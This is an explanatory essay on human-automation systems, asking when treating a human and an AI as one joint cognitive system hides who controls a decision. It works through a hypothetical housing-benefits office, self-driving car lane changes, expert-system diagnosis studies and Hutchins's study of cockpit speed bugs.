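# When Does Treating a Human and an AI as One System Hide Who Is in Control?

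## What it means to treat a human and an AI as one system

People who study work with machines often describe a person and a machine as a single system that perceives, decides and acts. This practice developed in research on nuclear power plants and other industrial control rooms, and writers on AI have since adopted it. It helps explain why some pairs of people and machines do well and others badly, but it can also make it hard to see which of the two made a particular decision.

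In a hypothetical housing office, a clerk handles applications for rent support. A program reads each application and recommends payment or refusal, and the clerk approves or rejects the recommendation. The program recommends refusing a family, the clerk approves the recommendation, and a refusal letter goes out. The office manager says that the clerk, who signed the letter, made the decision. A colleague who has watched the clerk approve several hundred recommendations in a row says that the program decided. A researcher who studies office work says that the clerk and the program decided together, and that anyone who considers them separately will misunderstand how the office works.

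All three have a point, and the researcher's answer has some forty years of theory behind it.

### Where the one-system description came from

In 1983 the psychologists Erik Hollnagel and David Woods named a new field with their paper *Cognitive Systems Engineering: New Wine in New Bottles*. They later set out the theory in two books on "joint cognitive systems", published in 2005 and 2006. Baxter (2011), in *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, lists the problems that prompted the work: computers were making workplaces more complex, firms were introducing the new technology clumsily, and existing models treated people as simple information processors. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant made these problems urgent.

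Hollnagel and Woods were arguing against two habits. One was using a list to divide work between humans and machines. In 1951 Paul Fitts, a pioneer of human factors engineering, proposed going through a system's functions and deciding whether a human or a machine should perform each one. Engineers nicknamed the result MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, argue that the comparison always judged humans by the standards of machines, which made the human look like an unreliable component to be fixed by training or design, or replaced by automation. Dividing work this way also requires assuming that it consists of separable tasks, and that a designer can give a task to either side without changing the rest. Later scales of "levels of automation" keep much of that assumption.

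The other habit was to end an accident report at operator error. *Perspectives on Human Error*, by Woods and Cook, gives an example from 1796, when the astronomer Maskelyne dismissed his assistant Kinnebrook because the assistant's observations did not match his own. Another astronomer, Bessel, studied the case and found systematic factors that made such observations imprecise. Hollnagel went further than most of his colleagues. According to *Cognitive systems*, Bade's (2008) review of the two books, he denied at a NATO conference in 1983 that "human error" refers to anything observable.

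If the fault lies in neither the person nor the machine, it is natural to study the pair. The early papers defined a cognitive system as one that pursues goals, adapts, and uses knowledge of itself and its surroundings to plan and change what it does. People clearly fit this definition and machines might, while a human-machine system taken as a whole is "definitely a cognitive system", according to a passage quoted in Flach (2017), *Engineering 'Cognitive Systems'*. The 2005 book no longer referred to symbols and knowledge. It defined a cognitive system as anything that can change its behaviour based on experience to achieve "anti-entropic ends", which roughly means keeping things in order when events push them towards disorder.

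A joint cognitive system is a cognitive system together with something else it works with. Sanderson (2017) explains in *Understanding Cognitive Work* that this may be another cognitive system, a physical object or even a set of rules. A person with a tool is a joint cognitive system, and so are two people working together, but a person alone is not. The analyst draws the boundary to suit the purpose of the study. In the housing office, it could include only the clerk and the program, or also the manager and the software supplier.

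Hollnagel and Woods call what happens inside the boundary "coagency". The word "interaction" suggests two separate parties passing messages across a screen, whereas "coagency" means that they act together and that the analyst should describe the action as theirs jointly. Baxter describes the method as asking what the joint system does and why, rather than how it does it. This is a reasonable way to study a cockpit, but working out who decided largely depends on knowing how the system did what it did.

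### Control as a property of the whole

The same choice shapes what the field means by control. Hollnagel and Lind (1982), in *Self-Reference as a Problem in the Control of Complex Systems*, set out the general problem with three systems:

- *A* is the process to be controlled. It has inputs *x* that a controller can adjust and outputs *y* that show its state.
- *B* is the environment, which disturbs the process through further inputs *z*.
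- *C* is the controller. It reads *y* and sets *x* so that the whole meets some goal in spite of *z*.

The scheme fits both a thermostat and a power station. Hollnagel and Lind state the problem so that the controller, *C*, can be a human operator, a computer, or a human and a computer sharing the decision. Their one condition is that the analyst must be able to state the goal of *C*, because otherwise nothing distinguishes the controller from the process.

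If *C* contains both the clerk and the program, the applications are *y*, the payments and refusals are *x*, and *C* is in control if the payments go where the rules intend. In one office, the clerk might work through every file and ignore the program, while in another the program settles every file and the clerk signs. If the two offices make the same decisions, the same *C* describes them both. The theory isn't mistaken, but it has no term for a division inside *C*.

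The later books keep this sense of "control". A joint system is in control when it performs in an orderly way under disturbance, as a tightrope walker does by staying on the rope. Researchers have based assessments on this definition. In *How to assess team performance in terms of control*, Palmqvist, Bergström and Henriqson use a model of Hollnagel's to judge how much control a team has, looking at the team's activity instead of sorting its behaviour into good and bad. A team can score well on such a measure regardless of who in it makes the decisions.

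Bade reports that Hollnagel and Woods take the purpose of the joint system to be, in practice, often the purpose of its human part, though an organisation may have purposes of its own. This seems to give the human priority, which deserves some suspicion. It is plausible for a pilot and an aeroplane, since both are going where the pilot wants to go. It is less plausible for the housing office, where the program's threshold for refusal might reflect a budget target that the clerk has never seen. In that case, the pair serves a purpose other than the clerk's.

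### Four things that ordinary speech runs together

"In charge" can mean at least four things, and in the housing office each of them can sit with someone different.

The clerk has *formal authority*, the right by rule or role to make or approve the decision. No letter goes out without her click.

The clerk has very little *ability*, meaning the ability to judge the case and act on that judgement in time. She gets ninety seconds a file and sees a recommendation and a score. The caseworker who interviewed the family has seen their payslips, knows the rules, and may reopen any file within a week, so she could change this result. But she assumes that the clerk has checked it, and does not look.

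*Effective influence* is how much a party's contribution actually changes the decision. Here the program has that influence, because reversing its recommendation would reverse the letter, while a different clerk working at the same pace would send the family the same letter.

*Responsibility*, the duty to answer for the result, falls on the head of the office, who has never opened the file but will have to defend the refusal before an appeal tribunal.

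Control, in the strict sense, is the ability to change an outcome, for one's own reasons, in the time available. By that definition, the caseworker is the only person in the story with control over this refusal, and she does not use it. The clerk signs the refusal but has no control over it. The program affects the result, but any reasons behind its recommendation probably belong to whoever chose its data and threshold. The office's rules would show who may sign and who must answer to the tribunal, but someone would have to look at how the work is done to learn who can change the outcome and who or what influences it.

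Woods (1985), one of the field's founders, analyzed a hypothetical "computer consultant" in *Cognitive Technologies*, of a kind that commercial developers were then under pressure to build. The user starts a session, the machine asks for data and offers a solution, perhaps with a justification, and the user accepts or overrides it. Woods observed that this design turns the human into an interface between the machine and the world. The person fetches data and filters out bad answers, while the machine controls the exchange.

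The person nevertheless answers for the outcome and has the authority "in principle" to override the machine. Woods doubted that the person has this authority in practice. A user who can only accept or reject what the machine offers is in what he called a "responsibility/authority double-bind". Some users reject whatever it offers and find reasons to call it unreliable. Others stop overriding it altogether because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them. People who refer a problem to a human specialist usually avoid this bind because they hand over authority and responsibility together. The consultant was imaginary, but Woods cited reports of the same bind among users of earlier decision aids and in an automated steel mill.

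### Predicting performance and attributing the result

Woods raised all this mainly as a complaint about performance. He wanted the pair to do better than either party could alone, and he warned that a badly coupled pair may do worse than the machine by itself. Treating the pair as one system is most useful for judging how well it performs. That description can be right about performance without showing whether the human or the machine determined a given result.

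A little arithmetic makes the gap visible. Suppose that every application has a right answer, pay or refuse, and that the program recommends it in a fraction *p* of cases. The clerk rejects a fraction *h* of the wrong recommendations and, by mistake, a fraction *f* of the right ones. A rejected recommendation turns into its opposite. The pair then gets the right answer in a fraction

*J* = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*h*

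of cases. In one office the program is right 92 per cent of the time and the clerk approves everything, so *h* and *f* are zero and *J* is 92 per cent. In another the program is right only 80 per cent of the time, but the clerk catches 70 per cent of its errors and wrongly rejects 2.5 per cent of its good recommendations. Again *J* is 92 per cent. Someone who measures the pairs as pairs will find no difference between them. Yet the first clerk changes no outcomes at all, and the second changes 16 in every hundred.

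The difference shows when something changes. If an update drops the program to 70 per cent, the first office also drops to 70, while the second stays at about 89 if its clerk keeps filtering as before. So even a reader who cares only about performance has some reason to ask what happens inside the pair.

A defender of the one-system description could object that the question makes no sense. Sanderson reports Woods's view that people, their tools and the world they work in are so entangled that nobody can understand the work by studying each alone and adding up the findings. Flach compares a human-machine system to a sports team, which is more than a collection of players. This is a good objection to Fitts's list and also applies to the arithmetic, because *h* and *f* are specific to this clerk working with this program. If the program is almost never wrong, she may well stop reading the files.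 But the objection does not rule out changing one party's contribution, keeping the rest of the arrangement fixed, and observing what happens to the outcome.

Hollnagel and Woods themselves offered ways to examine the roles within a joint system. According to Bade, their 2005 book distinguishes a tool that amplifies what the operator can do from one that interprets the world for the operator, who then knows the process only through what the machine shows. The program that gives the clerk her score is clearly the second kind. Their 2006 book contains a "First Law of Cooperative Systems", under which there is no cooperation if one party does it all. By that law, the clerk who approves everything is not cooperating with the program, although the two still fit the definition of a joint cognitive system.

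### Human leadership as an added rule

Recent writers on AI have adopted the idea of the joint cognitive system and added a rule about who leads it. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, builds a framework for "human-AI joint cognitive systems" in which the AI is a second cognitive agent beside the human. The framework uses the same model for both to describe how an agent perceives a situation, understands it and predicts what comes next. Xu adds that humans lead the collaboration and keep final decision-making authority. Xu offers human leadership as a safeguard because critics fear that the language of human-AI teams will cause people to lose control.

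In *Toward Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) treat the human-AI team as one unit of analysis and its members as partners of equal cognitive standing, but in the same passage they stress the human's dominant position and final say. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) rejects the word "leadership" for an AI in favor of "shared responsibilities", and adds a layer of hierarchy so that humans keep ultimate control. "Responsibility" there seems to mean a share of the tasks, which is different from being accountable to a tribunal.

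It is sensible enough to want humans to lead, but that goal doesn't follow from treating a human and an AI as one system. A system of two equal partners has no leader until somebody adds one, and these frameworks mostly add formal authority for the human. Whether the person can use that authority depends on the particular arrangement, so a designer's principle cannot settle it. The housing office's clerk, for example, already has the final say on every application but may not be able to exercise it in practice.

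## Name one decision and find each party's place in it

The clerk in the housing office has the final say on every application, but she has no say over the score at which the program recommends refusal or over which refusals a caseworker reopens. Who controls "the system" therefore depends on the decision, so an investigator should start by choosing one.

It helps to write the decision down with its alternatives and the moment it takes effect, for example "whether to pay or refuse this family, before the letter goes out". The wording matters because the clerk has a place in the decision about the letter but none in the scoring, which the program finishes before she opens the file.

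One person can also hold different positions in related decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiologist who uses an AI system to make diagnoses and also oversees it, overriding outputs that look inaccurate. When she sees the same fault repeatedly, she reports it to someone such as the developer. She can decide whether to override an output, but not whether to change the system.

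The usual vocabulary hides such differences. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that computer scientists use "human in the loop" for both an annotator whom a learning system repeatedly queries for labels and a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues more broadly that the loop metaphor obscures how people and machines produce a decision together.

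### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux propose sorting human roles by cause and effect. A human is a *gate* if the process cannot produce a decision without her contribution. She is a *switch* if the process produces a decision by default but she can prevent, change or override it. They reserve "human in the loop" for the gate and "human on the loop" for the switch.

A simple way to tell a gate from a switch is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. If the clerk is off sick for a day and the unsigned files pile up, she is a gate. If the letters go out anyway, she is at most a switch.

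Someone whose signature is required for a decision is a gate, even if signing has become routine. A supervisor who watches the process, but whose approval isn't required, makes no causal difference to a decision she lets through. She would have stopped a bad decision, though, and Baum and Laux count this readiness as a large part of effective oversight.

It is hard to tell a gate from a switch by looking at one case. When the person acting as a switch reverses a refusal, the reversal depends on her as much as an approval would if she were a gate. But every file needs the gate, while only the files she changes need the switch. Someone investigating a single overridden refusal therefore has to ask what would have happened to the files that nobody touched.

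Being a gate is also a weaker position than it sounds, since the housing clerk is a gate but hardly affects which letter goes out. Baum and Laux accept that a person who approves everything without judging it is a gate but not an overseer, and that an attentive switch may protect people better. They reserve "human oversight" for someone who is prepared and in a position to monitor the process and intervene, which is roughly what European law on high-risk AI requires.

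They also worry about having one person both operate the process and oversee it. Someone who has to act for the process to run is part of it, so she knows it well but may be too close to it to criticise it. Where nobody else could plausibly oversee it, they suggest having an independent person at another level of the organisation review patterns across many decisions. They also suggest designing the system to flag where the operator's judgement departs from an independent benchmark. They do not expect either measure to remove the conflict between the two roles.

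### Correction during, after and before operation

Switches differ in when a person can use them. Baum and Laux call correction *synchronous* when a person can intervene before a decision takes effect, for example while watching a live dashboard. It is *asynchronous* when she reviews daily logs or weekly audits and then adjusts the system, which changes later decisions but not the ones she reviewed. It is *anticipatory* when she sets limits or permissions before the system runs.

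Correction is synchronous if it happens before a decision takes effect and asynchronous if it happens after, however long the review takes. If the housing office held all its letters for a review on Friday, the reviewer would still count as synchronous despite the delay.

The caseworker, who may reopen any file within a week, is harder to place. If a refusal takes effect only when the week is over, she too is a synchronous switch. If it takes effect when the letter goes out, she can reverse a decision already made, and the scheme has no obvious place for her because it defines asynchronous correction by its effect on future decisions. This power is important to the family, so it seems better to record it separately than to force it into one of the three categories.

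Anticipatory correction needs a limit, or every choice a designer made would count as human control. Baum and Laux require the person to be shaping a live process, to be doing so for a particular setting, and to be able to inspect the results and revise the rules. A choice that nobody can revisit therefore counts as design rather than control. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) also recognises that oversight can take place before deployment.

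In the housing office, these conditions apply most obviously to the threshold for refusal. A manager who can look through last month's refusals and move the threshold has a corrective position over thousands of decisions she will never see. If the supplier fixed the threshold and nobody in the office can change it, nobody there holds that position, even if the manager's job description includes supervising the program.

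### Whether the human's judgement is independent

Two people in the same causal position may form their judgements quite differently, so Baum and Laux add a second dimension. In a *complementary* arrangement, the machine adds information to a judgement the human could in principle have reached by other means. In a *hybrid* arrangement, the human perceives or reasons through what the machine represents, so her judgement could not have had the same content without the machine.

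Gates can be of either kind. A judge deciding on parole may look at a program's estimate of the risk of reoffending, but she weighs it alongside her own legal reasoning and knowledge of the case. A surgeon using augmented reality sees scans, sensor data and AI-generated tissue classifications combined in her field of view. The operation cannot proceed unless she acts, but she relies on tissue boundaries she could not see without the overlay.

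Switches can also be complementary or hybrid. An operator overseeing warehouse robots can intervene based on her own view of the logistics. A clinician overseeing an early-warning system in intensive care may, after long use, have learned to recognise danger the way the system's models do. Baum and Laux argue that the system still influences her judgment even when she overrides it. They treat the difference between complementary and hybrid as one of degree, and leave measuring it to empirical work.

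This second dimension determines how well a gate works as a check. If the surgeon's overlay draws a boundary in the wrong place, she decides where to cut using a picture that contains the error. Requiring her to make the cut does not help catch the error unless she has other evidence about where the boundary is.

The arithmetic of the housing office makes the same point. Suppose that the clerk sees only the program's screen, and that the screen looks the same whether the recommendation is right or wrong. She then has no means of rejecting wrong recommendations more often than right ones. If she rejects a fraction *f* of both, and the program is right in a fraction *p* of cases, the share of correct results becomes

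*J* = *p* − *f*(2*p* − 1).

If the program is right 80 per cent of the time and the clerk rejects one file in ten, *J* falls to 74 per cent. As long as the program is right more than half the time, she does best by approving everything. She is necessary for every letter, but she can only reduce accuracy. A score that was lower for doubtful files would help her, but only with the errors that the score already reflects.

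Reading the payslips would give the clerk an independent basis for judgement, but seeing the recommendation could still pull her towards it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested this with pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue both on their own and with an AI's recommendation. Their estimates moved towards the AI's whether or not this made them more accurate, and the pull appeared stronger under time pressure. The experts still used their own judgement, since their unaided estimates carried slightly more weight than the AI's. But the estimates they made with the AI were not independent of it, even though they were able to make them alone.

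Accuracy figures may not reveal this kind of dependence. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) compared a system that gave recommendations with one built around hypotheses, in a web-based experiment with 290 people. Performance was identical, but with recommendations people required less evidence before reaching a judgement and made a different mix of errors. Experts were as susceptible as novices. An office that wants to know whether its clerks form their own view would do better to have them record it before the recommendation appears. They might still change their minds afterwards, but the office would have a record of the change.

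### Levels and stages of automation

Long before gates and switches, engineers described the human's position with a scale. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of underwater vehicles, with particular attention to their mechanical arms and sensors. Their ten levels of automation became the standard way to say how much a machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated the levels roughly as follows:

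1. The computer offers no help, and the human decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto, and then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the human afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the human only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if it decides to.
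10. It decides everything and ignores the human.

Parasuraman and colleagues also divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. A program might gather and analyse all the evidence for a decision while a human makes the choice unaided. This improves on a single number, because a reader can't tell from "level 5" alone who collected the facts.

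Baum and Laux object that the scale measures degree and so misses a change in kind. At level 5 the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves". At level 6 it goes ahead unless the human objects within a set time. If the housing office replaced its signature with a ten-minute veto window, it would move up one level, the same distance as going from three suggestions to one. But if the clerk was distracted, letters that used to wait for a signature would now go out.

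Level 7 arguably brings another such change, because a human who learns of an action only afterwards cannot stop it and can at most undo it or influence the next one. Baum and Laux offer their distinction as a complement to the levels, and the two work reasonably well together if the analyst marks where the human's role changes.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, makes the different criticism that a single scale from human control to full automation implies that more automation always means less human control. He puts the two on separate axes, so that a designer can aim for a high level of both. Anticipatory correction partly supports this, since a person can set firm limits on a process that then runs without her. But she controls the limits, and an investigator would still have to ask who controls a particular decision made within them.

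In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) argue that levels of autonomy are an incomplete basis for designing human-machine teams. Such levels take too little account of interdependence, the ways team members rely on each other. Their alternative, "coactive design", builds on a theory of joint activity and makes interdependence central. The designer asks what each party needs from the other to do its part, as well as how much the machine can do alone.

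At level 6, the clerk has a window in which to veto the program's decision. She relies on the program to show her the facts that would justify a veto, and the program relies on her for anything missing from its data, such as a payslip that arrived this morning. An office is at level 6 whether both of these exchanges work or neither does. This objection seems right, but it is mainly about designing a good team. Someone who accepts it and wants to know who made a decision still needs to establish whether the letter would have gone out without the clerk.

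Scales are still popular. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) is a scheme for rating the risk of AI agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps and choose their own actions. It adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels, which are named after the user's role and range from the "operator", who directs everything the agent does, to the "observer", who can only monitor. The word "level" does not make clear that an observer in this sense is neither a gate nor a switch.

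### One car and three decisions

Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change. The car chooses its own routes around traffic, though the driver can override them. In an emergency it brakes by itself, too fast for her to intervene, but she may be able to adjust the braking sensitivity in advance, perhaps within a range set by law. The table has a row for each decision. The entries for who confirms, overrides and adjusts come from Baum and Laux, and the others are plausible assumptions about such a car.

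| Decision | Who frames the options | Who proposes | Who selects | Who executes | Who can stop it in time | Who sets the rules beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change lane now | Car, from its sensor data | Car | Driver, by confirming or declining | Car | Driver, by not confirming | Manufacturer |
| Take another route to avoid traffic | Driver sets the destination; car finds the routes | Car | Car, unless the driver overrides it | Car | Driver, if she notices before the turning | Manufacturer; driver, through any route preferences |
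| Brake in an emergency | Car | Car | Car | Car | Nobody | Manufacturer and regulator; driver, within the permitted range |

The driver is a gate for the lane change and a synchronous switch for the route. For emergency braking, she has only anticipatory correction, and only if the car lets her adjust the settings. Any single answer to whether the driver controls the car would be wrong for at least two of these three decisions.

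The first column usually gets too little attention. The driver selects the lane change, but only from two options the car gives her. Her confirmation does not show that she considered a third option that might have been better, such as slowing down and staying behind the lorry. The housing clerk is in the same position when the screen offers "pay" and "refuse" but has no button for "ask the family for another document".

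A table like this has no column for how the driver forms her judgement, so a driver who checks her mirror before confirming a lane change and one who looks only at the car's display would have identical rows. If the sensors miss a motorcycle, the first driver may see it, and the second will probably confirm the lane change.

The entry about stopping the decision in time is the most likely to be wrong, because a party has to notice a decision to stop it. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) reviews research in which pilots had moved from scanning their instruments generally to checking particular indications that the automation was doing what they expected. This made them less likely to notice actions they did not expect. In one simulator study, nearly 25 per cent of the pilots who opened the display page containing the information needed to detect an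 error still missed it. The page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. An analyst who writes "driver" in that column should also record what the driver would have to notice, where the car displays it and how many seconds she has.

The table also doesn't show how much the driver's contribution actually changes the outcome, which has to be measured, or how control shifts during a journey. A driver may choose the route herself at the start, leave it to the car on the motorway and take over again when she sees an accident ahead.

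### Recording an episode over time

Lundberg and Johansson (2020), in *A framework for describing interaction between human operators*, designed a method for recording such changes, the Joint Control Framework. It keeps Hollnagel and Woods's idea of the joint cognitive system, but it also records when and where the human and the machine meet inside it. The analyst first lists the processes under control and the people and machines that control them. She then works out how abstract each exchange between them is, using six levels:

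- Level 6, *frames*: what kind of situation this is.
- Level 5, *effects*: the overall goals.
- Level 4, *values*: trade-offs and calculated measures, such as congestion.
- Level 3, *generic*: general plans and procedures.
- Level 2, *implementations*: how a plan applies here, with these resources and this timing.
- Level 1, *physical*: particular objects and their properties.

Finally, she draws the episode on six parallel lines, one for each level, in a chart called the Score. Time runs along the lines, as in written music. She marks a *perception point* where the operator can receive information, a *decision point* where the operator can decide what to do, and an *action point* where the operator can affect the process.

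Lundberg and Johansson do this for a landing clearance in a simulated air traffic control tower. The controller reads an aircraft's position and call sign on the radar, which is a perception point at level 1, and decides at level 6 that the aircraft is ready to land. She checks the wind, judges whether it fits the landing plan and passes the information to the pilot. Then she scans the runway, decides it is clear and gives permission to land. Almost everything she perceives is at the lowest level, and she works out the rest herself.

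Their other episode comes from a prototype for managing drone traffic over a city. At level 4, the operator sees a heat map of congestion or noise and sets a limit. The automation then allows fewer drones to take off. She can also check the refused flights one by one and overrule the refusals, which moves her work down to level 1. In Baum and Laux's terms, she corrects in advance when she sets the limit and acts as a switch when she overrules a refusal. The Score shows when she moves between these positions.

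The chart also shows mismatches between what someone decides and what she can see. A controller who sees only individual aircraft has to infer the overall situation. An operator who sees only a congestion map needs some way to find out which flights are causing the congestion. The housing clerk's score is much like the congestion map, but she has to decide about one family at a time.

Lundberg and Johansson also allow for the roles to reverse. When a ground proximity warning tells a pilot to "pull up", they argue, the pilot has no real choice but to obey, and it makes sense to treat the warning system as the controller and the pilot as what it controls. In a table like the one for the car, the pilot would still appear under "executes", and airline rules may well give the pilot formal authority over the aircraft. The Score also shows that the warning came first and left no time for any other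 decision.

The method has had little testing. Lundberg and Johansson had not measured how difficult or slow it is compared with other methods, or applied it in a complete design cycle, and they expected long episodes to need software support. Analysts also have to infer the decision points. They can film a controller looking at the runway and record her giving the clearance, but they have to infer when she decided between the two, from what she says or from their own thorough knowledge of the job.

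## Watch the work: what field studies found

The table for the self-driving car describes how such a car should work. An investigator drawing up a table for a real workplace will usually start from similar material, such as rules, job descriptions and the system's manual. These can be badly wrong about who does what, so someone has to check the table against the work itself.

*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) describes a nuclear power plant that Hirschhorn had studied. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission encouraged utilities to write detailed work procedures, and this plant's managers told staff to follow theirs to the letter. The procedures did not cover every situation and sometimes contradicted each other. Staff could not always do the job properly if they followed them strictly, and waiting for permission to deviate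 slowed the plant down. The staff responded with a "covert work system", which one worker described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said".

These workers chose which steps to follow, and they were held responsible for a poor result whether or not they had followed the procedure. A decision table drawn from the plant's rules would have listed them only as the people who carry out each step.

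Asking people about their work helps, but they may not mention choices that have become routine. Woods and colleagues describe an aircraft that has been de-iced and is waiting in the queue for take-off. The de-icing fluid wears off, so a long wait raises the risk of ice, but going back for a second treatment adds to the delay. Some crews think this through, while others apply a standard routine without noticing any conflict. A captain might well tell an interviewer, correctly, that the captain decides whether to go back. But whoever placed the de-icing area before the queue created the dilemma, and the captain might not think to mention that.

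### Following a case from start to finish

In a chapter of *Decision Making in Action*, edited by Klein, Orasanu and colleagues (1993), Woods describes a family of methods called process tracing. The researcher reconstructs how one case reached its outcome, including what information was available, what people noticed, and what they thought it meant. If the work involves running a plant or an aircraft, the researcher compares what the process was doing over time with what people believed it was doing. A mismatch between the two can explain an action that looks foolish afterwards.

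The evidence includes direct observation, logs of the data people called up and the actions they took, recordings of what team members said to each other, and their own accounts afterwards. Other experienced practitioners can watch the session or comment on the records. Woods recommends checking these sources against each other because each leaves something out. For example, a log might show that the housing clerk opened a payslip, but not whether she read it.

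To see who is in control, it helps to sort the record into three kinds of move: asking for information, proposing an answer, and redirecting the work. Someone redirects the work by rejecting a proposal, changing the question, or looking somewhere the other party had not pointed. If the program prompts the clerk for the family's rent and she types it in, the program is directing that part of the enquiry. She redirects it if she thinks the figure looks odd and phones the landlord.

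A lot of this happens silently, and researchers have several ways of bringing it into the open:

- They can ask the clerk to think aloud, which gives her an extra task.
- They can give one file to two clerks, who then have to talk to each other anyway, though people who usually work alone may behave differently in pairs.
- They can hide each document until the clerk asks for it. This shows what she wants to know and when, but she loses the chance to notice something she was not looking for.

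Each technique makes her thinking easier to observe by changing the work a little, so the researcher has to judge whether the change matters for the question being studied.

Researchers still have to infer people's intentions. Woods assumes that people act reasonably given what they know, what they want and how much time they have. He thinks this usually leaves only one or very few plausible explanations for an action by someone supervising an automated process. That seems fair for an operator who shuts a valve, but less so for a clerk who clicks "approve" after ninety seconds, because she would click the same way whether she had read the file and agreed or had not read it at all. To tell the difference, a researcher would need to watch her handle some files whose documents contradict the recommendation.

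The researcher's presence can also change what people do, and Woods advises spending enough time among them beforehand to keep this effect small. A researcher studying a refusal that went out last month can only reconstruct what happened. Woods calls any reconstruction "a fictional story". It deserves more confidence if it accounts for everything known about the case, but a later investigator may find a fact that does not fit.

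### When the machine directs the enquiry

In 1985, Woods analysed an imaginary computer consultant. *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine* (Roth, Bennett and Woods, 1987) reported on technicians diagnosing faults with a real expert system, a program designed to solve problems that would otherwise need a specialist. Like the imaginary consultant, the system directed the enquiry by asking the questions and presenting a diagnosis. A technician who wanted to reason about the fault had to do so separately, alongside this exchange.

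Woods and colleagues reported that this way of working was "very brittle in the face of complicating factors". It depended on the case going as the designers had expected, but real cases can involve a new kind of fault, an unusual condition, a bug in the program or a mistake by the technician. Suppose the program prompts the technician for the voltage at one test point and he measures the one beside it. The reading looks normal, so the program rules out the faulty part, and all its later questions concern parts that work. To recover, somebody has to suspect the earlier answer and go back to it, but the technician's job in this design is to answer the next question.

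Woods and colleagues conclude that the technician remained responsible for the diagnosis while the machine had taken over "effective authority" by controlling how the problem was solved. The earlier decision table would not show this well, because it would list the program as proposing a diagnosis and the technician as accepting or rejecting it. By the time he can do either, the program's questions have already determined which parts he examined. An investigator should therefore record who chose each question as well as who approved the diagnosis.

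The technician can also be blamed for rejecting a correct diagnosis, for accepting a mistaken one, or for rightly distrusting the machine but then failing to find the fault himself. People who judge him afterwards know how the case ended, which he didn't know when he had to choose. Woods and colleagues quote Billings's (1991) principle for designing aircraft automation, that people who remain responsible for safe operation "must retain effective authority".

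Written instructions can direct people in much the same way. In studies reported by Woods and colleagues, nuclear plant operators following written instructions during simulated and actual emergencies had two kinds of difficulty. Some kept following the instructions after circumstances had changed. Others saw that the instructions no longer fitted but adapted them badly, for example by missing a side effect. If managers treat both as errors, an operator has no safe choice when the instructions stop fitting. In an experiment by Smith and Goodman (1984), people assembling an electrical circuit made more mistakes when they had only a list of steps than when the instructions also explained how the device worked. This suggests that people need to understand the purpose of a step before they can depart from it sensibly.

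Human experts can also take over an enquiry. Woods describes research by Alty and Coombs (1980) on advice sessions for university computer users. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser asked for particular facts, thought about them and announced a solution, with little explanation. This usually solved a problem, but often not the user's actual problem. In the more successful sessions, a user with some expertise and a specialist shared control over which facts mattered and how to define the problem.

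The housing program could fail a family in the same way. If an applicant ticks the wrong box, the program might correctly refuse the application as written, even though the family qualifies for support. A study that compared the recommendation with the form would count it as a success. A researcher who followed the case would see that nobody had asked the family what they meant.

Taking back control can also require a lot of work. Woods quotes a 1984 description of a program for designing integrated circuits, which lays out nearly the whole circuit and leaves five wires for the engineer to connect. The engineer is free to change anything but doesn't know why the program placed the parts where it did, and so has to rethink the entire design. In such cases, it helps to record how much work the person must do to redirect the machine, because a right to intervene is of little use if it means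 starting from scratch.

### How a cockpit remembers

The strongest case for describing people and equipment as one system comes from airline cockpits. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins follows one small task on the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet. He is a cognitive scientist with a commercial pilot's certificate, and he had observed more than 100 airline flights from the cockpit.

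A wing shaped for fast flight does not give enough lift at landing speed. As the aircraft slows down, the crew extend its slats and flaps, which make the wing larger and change its shape. Each setting has a minimum safe speed that depends on the aircraft's weight, so the crew need the right set of speeds for this particular landing, and they need it when they are busy. They obtain it as follows:

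1. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, the pilot who is not flying reads the weight from a display, for example 121,600 pounds, and turns a booklet of cards to the page for 122,000 pounds.
2. That pilot puts the card where both can see it. It gives 227 knots as the minimum speed with slats and flaps retracted, for instance, and 128 knots as the landing speed with the flaps at 40 degrees.
3. The pilot reads the speeds aloud and the flying pilot repeats them. Each pilot slides small markers, known as speed bugs, to the chosen speeds around the edge of an airspeed dial.
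4. Some ten to fifteen minutes later, as the needle falls towards a marker, the flying pilot calls for the next flap setting. The other pilot checks that it suits the speed and moves the handle.

Neither pilot has to keep the number 227 in mind. Instead of recalling a speed and comparing it with a reading, they have the easier task of seeing whether a needle is near a marker. Hutchins argues that it is a mistake to call the markers memory aids, because they leave the pilots' own memories unchanged. The pilots use another marker on the final approach in a way its designers never planned. Its base is about ten knots wide, so if the needle points to any part of it, the aircraft is within five knots of its target.

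Hutchins therefore attributes the memory to the cockpit as a whole, including the card, the dials, the markers, the spoken exchanges and what the two pilots remember. This is convincing because a psychologist who tested only the pilots' memories could not explain how the crew sets the right flaps at the right speed, and might wrongly predict that they would forget.

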